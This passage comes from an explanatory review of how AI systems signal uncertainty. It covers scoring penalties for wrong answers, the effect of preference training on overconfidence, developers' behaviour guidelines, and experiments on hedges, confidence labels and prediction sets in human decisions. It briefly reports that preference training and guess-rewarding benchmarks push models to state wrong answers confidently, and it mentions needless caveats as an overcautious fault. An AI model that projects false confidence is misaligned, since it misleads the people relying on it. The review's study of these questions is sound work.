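A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost k points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering, so answering pays when

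p > k / (1 + k).

The bank's lending rule also applies here, with a wrong answer in place of a default. With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing is worthwhile at any chance of being right above zero. A penalty of 1 raises that threshold to 0.5, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 0.9. With a penalty of 1, the model in the example would score 60 by saying it does not know and 28 (64 − 36) by guessing.

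The net score on AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, which suits a quiz better than a hospital. The penalty also determines which model scores highest. On the figures above, Opus 5.5 beats Gemini 4 Carbon only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. With a penalty of 9, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 18 and Opus 5.5 about −91. Kalai and colleagues proposed that the main benchmarks state their penalty in the instructions, so that a model could adjust its caution to the task. They doubted that a few extra tests for hallucination would help much while the other leaderboards kept rewarding guesses.

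Training on human preferences can also make models overconfident. To make a model more helpful, developers show people pairs of replies, ask which is better and train the model to write more replies like the ones they chose. If people tend to choose the reply that sounds sure, this training will remove hedges even where they were justified. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after such training and examined the data used in it. The paper identified the training as a key contributor to overconfidence and found that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

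The models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 seldom hedged unless told to. When told to express their confidence, most used phrases such as "I'm certain" more often than phrases of doubt, and 47% of the answers with a confident phrase were wrong. Answers with a phrase of doubt were wrong more often, 68% of the time, so the phrases carried some information. Developers have changed their methods since then, and the fall in GPT models' guess rate suggests that they can train a model to guess less.

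### What the developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents that describe how their models should behave. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before.

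Suppose a plain answer is worth 1 point if right and −2 if wrong, a hedged answer is worth 0.5 if right and −0.5 if wrong, and declining to answer is worth 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, a plain answer has an expected value of 3p − 2 and a hedged one has an expected value of p − 0.5. The model should decline to answer when p is below 0.5, hedge when it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and answer plainly above that. A heavier penalty for confident mistakes would widen the range in which the model should hedge. A 2025 version of the Model Spec added a guideline to mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does, so a model should mention doubt about a drug dose but usually doesn't need to mention doubt about the spelling of a minor character's name.

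Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats being calibrated and open about its confidence as part of Claude's honesty. It also lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant, so a model that hedged every sentence would not meet its standard either. OpenAI's ranking is based on a reply's value to the user, whereas Anthropic's rule is based on whether the reply represents Claude's confidence accurately. The two would differ over a doubt that changes nothing for the user, which OpenAI's guideline allows the model to leave out.

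Guess rates of 50% and 59% suggest that the companies' models often fall short of these standards on hard factual questions, but they don't show by how much, because the benchmark's four grades don't separate hedged wrong answers from confident ones. If the hospital opened in 1962, "It was probably 1964" and "It was 1964" are both graded incorrect. To measure the shortfall, someone would have to count how many of the wrong answers came with a warning.

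## When can an admission of doubt improve a human decision?

Even if a model attached a warning to every wrong answer, the warnings would help only if they led people to make better decisions. Whether they do depends on how people act on the AI's advice, which researchers call reliance.

### Trust and reliance

People's trust in an AI system, which is an attitude, can differ from their reliance on it, which is behaviour. A nurse may dislike a hospital's software but follow it because the rules require it, while a recruiter may trust a ranking mainly because it matches her own opinion. Asking them how they feel about the software would not show whether they follow it at the right times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is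 wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice.

People can make worse decisions when they rely too little on an AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the experimenters told participants that an AI had been about 76% accurate in the past. After seeing its predictions, participants gave the right answer only 49.8% of the time. If the AI was as accurate as described, they would have done far better by accepting every prediction. The more confident participants were beforehand, the less likely they were to adopt a prediction that contradicted them.

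Most of the 22 experiments measured the accuracy of the final decision, but accuracy can hide how people reached it. Suppose a doctor and an AI diagnose the same 100 patients. Both are right about 50, only the AI is right about 30, only the doctor is right about 10, and both are wrong about the other 10. A doctor who adopts every AI diagnosis ends up with 80 right. A doctor who switches to the AI's answer in 24 of the 30 cases, and stands firm in 8 of the 10, ends up with 82. Two newer measures distinguish them much better:

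relative AI reliance = correct switches to the AI / cases where only the AI was right

relative self-reliance = correct refusals to switch / cases where only the person was right

The obedient doctor scores 1 and 0, and the discerning one scores 0.8 and 0.8. Both measures leave out cases where the doctor and the AI were both wrong. An older method counts those cases as over-reliance if the final answer is still wrong, even though the advice may not have changed the doctor's answer. The newer measures require people to give an answer before they see the advice, which is easier to arrange in an experiment than on a hospital ward.

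### What a warning has to do

Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 cases correctly and flags 25 as doubtful. The flagged cases include 15 of its 20 errors, so it is right in 10 of the 25 flagged cases and 70 of the other 75. A person accepts the 75 unflagged answers and decides the flagged cases without the AI's help. The table compares this with two less favourable situations.

| Errors among the flagged cases | Person's accuracy on flagged cases | Right answers from the AI | Right answers from the person | Team's total |
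|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 60% | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| 15 of 20 | 40% | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| 5 of 20 (random flags) | 60% | 60 | 15 | 75 |

The AI would score 80 by itself, so the flags help in the top row, make no difference in the middle one and do harm in the bottom one. If n is the number of flagged cases, h the person's accuracy on them and a the AI's accuracy on them, the change in the number of right answers is

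n × (h − a).

In the top row, this is 25 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 5. The flags must catch errors, which lowers a, and the person must do better than the AI on the flagged cases. As with deferral, the person's overall accuracy is a poor guide to h.

Flags have less potential to improve a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan. If the AI were right about only 40% of flagged applicants, its developer could reverse those answers and get 60% right without human help. The person therefore has to beat an accuracy of at least 50% on the hardest cases. An accuracy of 40% is more plausible when there are several possible answers, as in many diagnoses.

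The calculation also depends on people acting on the flags. If the person in the top row accepts the AI's answer in 10 typical flagged cases, the expected gain falls from 5 to 3. If she also overrules unflagged answers, her results will probably get worse, because 93% of those answers are right.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Suppose the AI's 20 errors are 10 wrongful refusals and 10 wrongful acceptances. A cautious reviewer might cut the total to 15, of which 13 are wrongful refusals. The team is more accurate, but it refuses 13 suitable people instead of 10, and Humble AI is meant to prevent such refusals.

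### When people and the AI find the same cases hard

An early experiment on confidence scores illustrates the middle row. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made a prediction, then chose between it and the AI's. Some also saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people.

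Participants who saw the AI's confidence scores switched to its answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, which was sensible because the scores were well calibrated. But their final decisions were no more accurate. They seldom disagreed with the AI when its confidence was high, so they had little to gain by switching, and when its confidence was low, they found the case hard too. The AI was right 75% of the time and participants working alone 65%, and the AI did better at every level of confidence.

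Zhang and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains the result, though they did not test the explanation. Each combination of conditions had only nine participants, so the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement. Half the participants could see marital status, which their AI did not use. This extra information did not help them much either, but leaving it out lowered the AI's accuracy by only about one percentage point. A doctor who has examined the patient may have a much larger advantage over an AI.

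### When a less accurate AI gives better help

If people have something to add, a better confidence signal can help more than a more accurate AI. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) worked out when this happens. They use AUROC to measure discrimination, or how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and call it "metacognitive sensitivity".

The two extremes are the easiest to calculate. Let θ be the AI's accuracy and c the person's. If the AI's confidence is uninformative and the person's own confidence never varies, the person does best by following whichever of the two is more accurate overall. If the AI's confidence identifies its errors perfectly, the person can accept every right answer and decide the rest, for a joint accuracy of θ + (1 − θ)c. For example, a person who is right 55% of the time would reach 66% accuracy with a 66% accurate AI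 whose confidence is uninformative, but about 80% (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.55) with a 55% accurate AI whose confidence identifies its errors perfectly.

For signals between these extremes, Li and Steyvers assume that the person knows what each confidence level means and accepts the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than their own. Let d be the gap between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The joint accuracy is then

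c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)],

where r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2, logit x is log(x / (1 − x)), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first square brackets hold the share of cases that the person decides, and multiplying by c gives the share they get right. The last term is the share in which the person accepts a right answer from the AI. A given d corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2).

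To test the theory, the researchers showed 110 people short animations of falling dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answers. Each worked with one of five AI assistants, whose accuracy and AUROC the researchers had set. The last column below gives the formula's result for someone who is right 55% of the time, the participants' average before advice.

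| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The 55% accurate assistant led to better decisions than the three 66% accurate assistants with weaker signals. Participants also came close to the formula's predictions, although the formula assumes an ideal decision-maker. They saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn what the AI's confidence meant. Most decision-makers lack this feedback. A recruiter, for example, never finds out how most rejected candidates would have done.

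The task also largely removed the problem of overlap between the AI's errors and people's. Every animation had 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others, so there was no obvious reason for the AI's errors to fall on animations that people found harder. The formula also assumes no overlap, because c does not fall when the AI is doubtful. The benefit also depends on an unusually good signal. The best signals for gpt-oss-120b, the language model discussed earlier, had an AUROC of about 0.8. In the experiment, raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.76 was associated with a gain of only two points in final accuracy.

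The advantage also disappears if the person can rarely correct the AI. In Li and Steyvers' example, someone who is right only 1% of the time should always follow the AI, so the more accurate AI is the better choice regardless of how the AIs signal uncertainty.

### Showing several options

A confidence score can show a doctor that an answer is doubtful without suggesting what else it might be. A conformal prediction set, the kind of list that TRUECAM produces for lung slides, gives the alternatives and contains the right answer at a rate the developer chooses, such as 95%. A good method produces longer lists for harder cases, so the length also indicates how uncertain the system is.

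The guarantee holds on average across all patients, not for each patient. If 80% of patients are typical and 20% are unusual, the lists could contain the right diagnosis for 99% of the typical patients but only 79% of the unusual ones, and still contain it for 95% overall. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, note that some researchers have wrongly described such lists as personalised measures of uncertainty.

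They also point out that a set does not show how likely each option is. A doctor whose list contains eczema and melanoma cannot tell whether the chance of melanoma is 10% or 50%. This matters if she has to weigh the harm of a delay against the burden of an urgent referral, but hardly matters if she always prepares for the worst option. Probabilities can also mislead her when she has information the model lacks. The model's estimate of a 70% chance of eczema may be correct for patients with similar photographs, but this patient may have just told her that the mark has been growing.

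Some lists also contain options an expert would dismiss. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the lists from three methods with sets of labels several experts had assigned to the same images. The lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

### Do the lists help people?

The clearest evidence that admitting doubt can improve decisions comes from Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: recognising objects photographed from odd angles, naming the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Some people had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw conformal sets, which contained the right answer about as often as the three-answer lists did. People with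 conformal sets were the most accurate in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who always saw three answers.

But on emotions, the model's own top answer was right 67.2% of the time, more often than the assisted humans were. The model also beat them at classifying names, although people recognised objects better than the model did, even without help. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would have done better to automate the emotion and name tasks.

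It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from admitting doubt. The conformal sets were shorter on average, with 2.49 options instead of three on the emotion task, and people do better with fewer options. People gained the most when the set contained a single answer, which signalled that the model was confident. Long sets marked cases that people found hard even without help, much as low confidence did in the census experiment.

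Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found a more mixed result with 600 people and 1,000 possible labels. Some of the images were distorted with heavy blur, snow or frost. On the easy distorted images, people who saw conformal sets were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for people who saw one answer with its confidence. The table gives accuracy on the hard distorted images, grouped by the length of their conformal sets.

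| What people saw | Sets averaging 30 options | Sets averaging 91 options |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| One answer with its confidence | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Ten answers with their confidence | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

The sets nearly doubled accuracy in the first group of images. In the second, people did just as well without any advice as they did with sets of 91 options. Showing a single answer made people less accurate in both groups. That answer was almost always wrong on these images, so the drop suggests that people relied on it too much, even though its confidence was on the screen. The researchers suggest that withholding predictions may sometimes be better.

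The conformal guarantee did not apply to the distorted images, because they differed from the images used to choose the limit. The sets still contained the right label for 90% of the hard distorted images in the experiment, mostly because the sets became very long. A different kind of change to the images could produce short sets that omit the right label, and people would have no warning.

### Should people have to choose from the list?

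In both of those trials, people could choose an answer that was not on the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether that option helps. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories. One version of the system made people choose from the list, and the other let them go outside it by choosing "Other". People who had to choose from the list were consistently more accurate across the settings that worked well.

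If a list contains the right answer in 95 of 100 cases, choosing an answer outside it can help in at most five and is always a mistake in the other 95. People would need to be very good at recognizing those five cases to benefit from going outside the list. In this experiment, people working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%, so people's reasons for overruling it were often poor. An expert with information that the classifier lacks might have better reasons.

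Forcing people to choose from a system's list also harms some people whom a free choice would have helped. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies cases in which a person would have been right alone but fails because of the system. Suppose a doctor would diagnose 76 of 100 patients correctly without help and 85 with a compulsory list. The list might have corrected 14 mistakes and caused five new ones. Those five patients may well be the unusual ones whose conditions the lists tend to miss. The paper's method lets a hospital limit how often this happens, but the researchers found a trade-off between that limit and overall accuracy in their tests.

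An expert's judgement is better protected when the AI refines the expert's own list, as in the method of Noorani and colleagues. The hospital sets two limits. For example, the AI may remove a right answer from the expert's list at most 5% of the time, and it must recover at least 70% of the right answers that the expert left out. In tests on images, medical questions and numerical predictions, the combined lists contained the right answer more often than the expert's or the AI's own list, were shorter, or both. The researchers evaluated the lists but not the decisions people made with them.

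## What happened when people were shown an AI's uncertainty?

A chatbot usually has to show any uncertainty about an answer in the wording of its reply. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether such wording changes what people do. They asked 404 online workers in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. Everyone could search the internet.

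One group had no AI. The other groups read replies that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Some participants saw only replies that began with a plain "Yes" or "No". For others, half the replies began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", or an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The replies were otherwise the same.

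| What participants saw | Answers that matched the AI's | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI replies | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the replies | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the replies | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by six points and raised accuracy by nine, and both changes were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same directions, but these were not statistically significant. The difference in accuracy between the two wordings could also be due to chance, so the experiment provides stronger evidence that hedges can help than that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones.

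A plausible explanation is that the wording changed what people blamed for the system's doubt. When the researchers asked why the system had expressed doubt, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the system's limits, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. People who think a question is hard for everyone have less reason to believe they can improve on the AI's answer.

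The hedges also affected how accurately people answered when a reply had none. With unhedged replies, people in the first-person group answered 73.6% of questions correctly, compared with 63.9% in the group that saw only plain replies. With hedged replies, the first-person group did only slightly better, at 75.7%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from general wariness of the system rather than from the hedge on a particular answer.

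### Was the lost reliance harmless?

Kim and colleagues chose questions so that the AI was right on four of the eight, and they placed the hedges at random. Someone who always agreed with this AI would score 50%, as would someone who always disagreed. Distrusting it therefore doesn't lower a person's score on average, and replacing its answers with a quick search will probably raise it. The people who had no AI did best, and they reported using their own internet search 93% of the time.

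A more accurate AI would make the same wariness expensive. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If a is the AI's accuracy, L the loss on its right answers and G the gain on its wrong ones, random hedges change people's accuracy by

(1 − a) × G − a × L.

First-person hedges lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when it was wrong, so they help only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on right answers and raised it by 15.2 on wrong ones, so they stop helping at about 57%. If an AI is right 90% of the time, hedges added at random would lower people's accuracy by about two points with first-person wording and nine with impersonal wording.

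These figures are rough. The researchers called this part of their analysis exploratory, and people might react differently to a system they had found reliable. The comparison with the plain-reply group also favors hedging more, since people who saw hedges were more accurate when the AI was wrong and no less accurate when it was right. But an accurate AI's hedges need to fall mostly on its mistakes.

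### Putting the hedge on the mistake

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how much the placement of hedges matters. In the study's puzzle, a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which of 24 similar pieces to place, but cannot see the AI's board. "The pink spiral piece" is ambiguous if two pieces fit that description. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and asked whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or give a clearer instruction. Only about 36% of the AI's moves were right.

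The last column below gives the number of right moves people would accept plus the number of wrong moves they would reject, out of 100 moves of which 36 are right.

| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Good decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's default message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 42 |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56 |
| Description, and hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67 |
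| Description, and hedges based on the model's entropy | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54 |
| Default message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68 |

With the default message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Precise descriptions and hedges on known errors together cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 36%, and the descriptions account for about half of that drop. A description lets people check the piece against their own instruction, while a hedge only suggests that they should.

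The researchers used the answer key to place those hedges, which no working system could do. They hedged about half the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People also became less willing to accept wrong moves that had no hedge, which again looks like general wariness. The wariness helped them here because nearly two-thirds of the moves were wrong.

For a version that a developer could use, Poelitz and colleagues asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the entropy of those probabilities exceeded 1.34 nats. This flagged 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. If moves had been flagged at random, about 64% of them would have been wrong. The flags cut people's acceptance of correct moves that were flagged from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of wrong moves that were not flagged rose from 56% to 62%.

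The researchers conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. People did slightly worse with them than with descriptions alone, although the differences were not statistically significant. The harm would probably be larger with a better AI. If 80 of 100 moves were right and people still accepted moves at the same rates, they would make about 71 good decisions with descriptions alone and 58 with the entropy hedges.

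Entropy was a poor guide partly because a model often put most of its probability on one wrong piece rather than spreading it over the pieces that resembled the target. When the researchers filled the board with these look-alikes, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but entropy hardly changed.

Asking the person would often have been more useful than hedging, because they knew which piece they meant. But in the picture version of the task, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 placed its questions reasonably well, asking on 22.3% of the turns where the recorded move had been wrong and 11.1% of those where it had been right. The low rates reflect what the models do by default, since a similar model asked almost every time when BODHI prompted it to.

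(In reviewing earlier work, Poelitz and colleagues write that the hedges of Kim and colleagues did not improve accuracy. The first-person hedges did. The mistake may come from the comparison of hedged and unhedged replies within each group, where accuracy hardly differed.)

### High, medium or low confidence

A confidence label rates every answer, not just the doubtful ones that a hedge would mark. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The "AI" was a script that answered 10 of the puzzles correctly. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles without help.

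Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, but by only two points when the label was backwards.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated" and the backwards ones "miscalibrated", but calibration normally describes many answers together. Even a perfectly calibrated AI makes some confident mistakes, which the researchers would count as miscalibrated. Their result is closer to a finding about discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

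The result also doesn't mean that an employer would gain 18 points by replacing a badly calibrated system with a well calibrated one. Every participant used the same AI, whose labels matched its advice on eight puzzles and were backwards on seven. The two sets contained different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap. The gap also depends on how often the AI was right in each set, because wrong advice can do little to raise accuracy. Every piece of advice had a label, so the experiment can't show whether a label is better than none.

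Participants who started with a wrong answer rejected right advice more often than they adopted it when the AI showed low confidence, but adopted it more often than they rejected it when the AI showed high confidence. High confidence on wrong advice also made people more likely to abandon a right answer of their own. An AI that labels too many good answers as doubtful will therefore lead people to reject some of them, even if it makes fewer confident mistakes.

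### A score for each word, step or answer

A long reply can be right about one fact and wrong about the next, and a single uncertainty label would hide the difference. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared more and less detailed displays of uncertainty in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They asked 192 people in the United States, excluding medical workers, eight medical questions like those Kim and colleagues had used. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies in advance, and half were wrong.

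Some participants saw the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer, given as a single score. Others saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A word-level display shaded each word red, with darker shades for words the model had given lower probabilities. A word with a probability of 0.7 had an uncertainty score of 0.3.

| Uncertainty display | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
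|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

No display of the AI's uncertainty reliably changed people's accuracy. Shading individual words to show uncertainty raised agreement with right replies from 83% to 89%, but also with wrong ones from 52% to 57%. With an AI that is right half the time, those changes roughly cancel out.

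Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people agreed more when shown the AI's doubt because the word-level cues reassured them. Most words in a sentence are easy to predict from the words before them, so a reply can have little red shading even when its answer is a guess. If a wrong reply begins with "No", that may be the only word that deserves a warning. Word probabilities also include doubt about phrasing, so some of the shading will be irrelevant. Some participants said the shading helped them see what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

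The step-level diagram had a different drawback. People clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. Agreement did not rise, and people were less sure of their own answers. They may have treated the diagram as a check on the reply, but the same model produced both, so a false claim could easily appear in both.

More checking might not have helped much. One participant reported verifying every answer carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. The scores may also have been too optimistic. The researchers did not correct them for overconfidence because they wanted to test what current systems would realistically display. The displays also differed in where the scores came from and how they looked, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail.

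### People absorb the AI's confidence

People often decide whether to take an AI's advice by comparing its confidence with their own. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that seeing the AI's confidence changes people's own, which is a problem for this comparison. They had 270 people predict incomes from census records, the task that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had used. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. In the middle stage, the AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%.

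The researchers measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The gap narrowed once people could see the AI's confidence, and it was still narrower than at the start after the AI was removed. The effects were modest, at about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. They were weaker when people were told after each prediction whether they had been right. With this feedback, the gap in the last stage did not differ reliably from the gap in the first.

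Participants' own accuracy stayed at about 64%, so the AI's confidence was a poor guide to how confident most of them should be. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence would make them more overconfident. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time and raises their confidence from 70% to 76% after working with the AI doubles their overconfidence from six points to 12. Participants who were more confident than the AI could benefit, because moving towards its confidence reduced their overconfidence.

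People's confidence also became a poorer guide to their accuracy. In the first stage, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). In the later stages there was no reliable relationship. Li, Yang and colleagues found that when the AI acted as an adviser, people whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly also tended to make less accurate final decisions, though the correlation was weak. Everyone in the experiment worked with the AI, so there is no comparison with people who made 120 predictions without it.

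*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a smaller sign of the same influence. Participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

When people distrust an AI's answer but have no better one, the sensible response is to decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied whether people still do this when AI advice is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know". The researchers chose details that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

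In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. When the advice appeared automatically, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for those who saw no advice.

The extra answers were mostly wrong. In the experiments that recorded correctness, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, while those with AI got 9.2%. Some people must have accepted the AI's wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly themselves. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI averaged 76 out of 100, while those without it averaged 30.

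Financial incentives helped only a little. In some conditions, the researchers paid 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 50%. In the first experiment with payments, people with AI declined 2% of the questions and got 17% right. At those rates, they would lose about 38 cents over six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI. The payments slightly reduced how often people consulted the AI.

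These experiments probably exaggerate the damage that AI does in ordinary use, because the advice was deliberately wrong. Several newer models answered most of the film questions correctly at least some of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not vary whether the AI expressed doubt. The obvious next step is to add "I'm not sure, but" to some replies and see whether more people decline to answer. Kim and colleagues couldn't observe whether people would decline, because their participants had to choose "Yes" or "No".

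### Why the results differ

The table compares the six studies. The column for the AI's accuracy covers only the questions or moves that the researchers used.

| Study | People and task | AI's accuracy | How the AI's doubt appeared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 404 online workers, medical questions | 50% | Hedges placed at random | Accuracy rose from 64% to 73% with first-person hedges |
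| Fregosi and colleagues | 184 adults, logic puzzles | 50% | High, medium or low labels | Accuracy rose 20 points with matching labels and two with backwards ones |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | 192 people outside medicine, medical questions | 50% | Scores for words, steps or answers | No reliable change in accuracy |
| Poelitz and colleagues | 210 online participants, puzzle moves | 36% | Hedges on known errors or by entropy | Known-error hedges helped, entropy hedges did not |
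| Li, Yang and colleagues | 270 online participants, income predictions | 80% | Percentages | People's confidence moved towards the AI's |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 3,132 online participants, film details | Near 0% | Not varied | "I don't know" answers nearly disappeared |

In five of the six studies, the AI was right half the time or less. That makes over-reliance easy to observe, but also makes almost any warning look helpful. An AI that was right nine times in ten would provide a much harder test, because most misplaced hedges would then fall on answers that people should accept.

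The signals also varied in how well they identified errors. Poelitz and colleagues compared two kinds of hedge with the same wording. Both made the AI sound about equally unsure, but people made better decisions only when the hedges fell on known errors. Li and Steyvers found the same pattern with coloured dots, but their participants could learn from feedback what the AI's confidence meant, which people have little chance to do over eight medical questions.

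A warning is also more useful to someone who can act on it. A precise description let the puzzle participants compare the piece with their own instruction. The medical questions were harder to settle, even with a search engine. People may struggle with the same cases as the AI, as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suspected in their census experiment.

Finally, people may misplace their trust in AI less than they used to, leaving less for a display of uncertainty to correct. Without such a display, participants agreed with the AI 81% of the time in Kim and colleagues' September 2023 experiment, but only 67% of the time in the later one by Villavicencio and colleagues. Many participants in the later experiment said they already knew AI could be wrong and checked its answers anyway. The two studies used different AI models and recruited people from different websites, so this comparison is only suggestive.

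### Would professionals react in the same way?

None of the six studies tested professionals at their own work. The recruiters who saw the hiring prototype only discussed a demonstration.

Research with professionals has begun on a small scale. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a forecasting tool with experts and found that they were less confident in their decisions when the tool showed its uncertainty. Confidence was not significantly related to performance, so we can't infer much from the drop about whether their decisions got better or worse.

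Trials with pharmacists have been more realistic. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* randomly assigned licensed American pharmacists to an AI that did or did not display its certainty. Each pharmacist made 100 mock medication checks with the AI's help and 100 without. A related eye-tracking trial, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, used the same medications for both kinds of AI help. This avoids a problem in the study by Fregosi and colleagues, where the effects of the labels were mixed with those of the puzzles. Employers could test recruiters in a similar way.

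Professionals may also have the opposite problem from online volunteers and trust AI too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists received AI advice, though it did not test the effect of showing the AI's uncertainty. In 1,384 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and the doctor switched to the right answer in only 139. In 569 cases, the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 487. Better warnings that the AI could be wrong would have prevented at most 82 mistakes of that kind, while good reasons to believe the AI when it was right could have helped in up to 1,245 cases.

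## Does admitting doubt earn trust, and who bears its costs?

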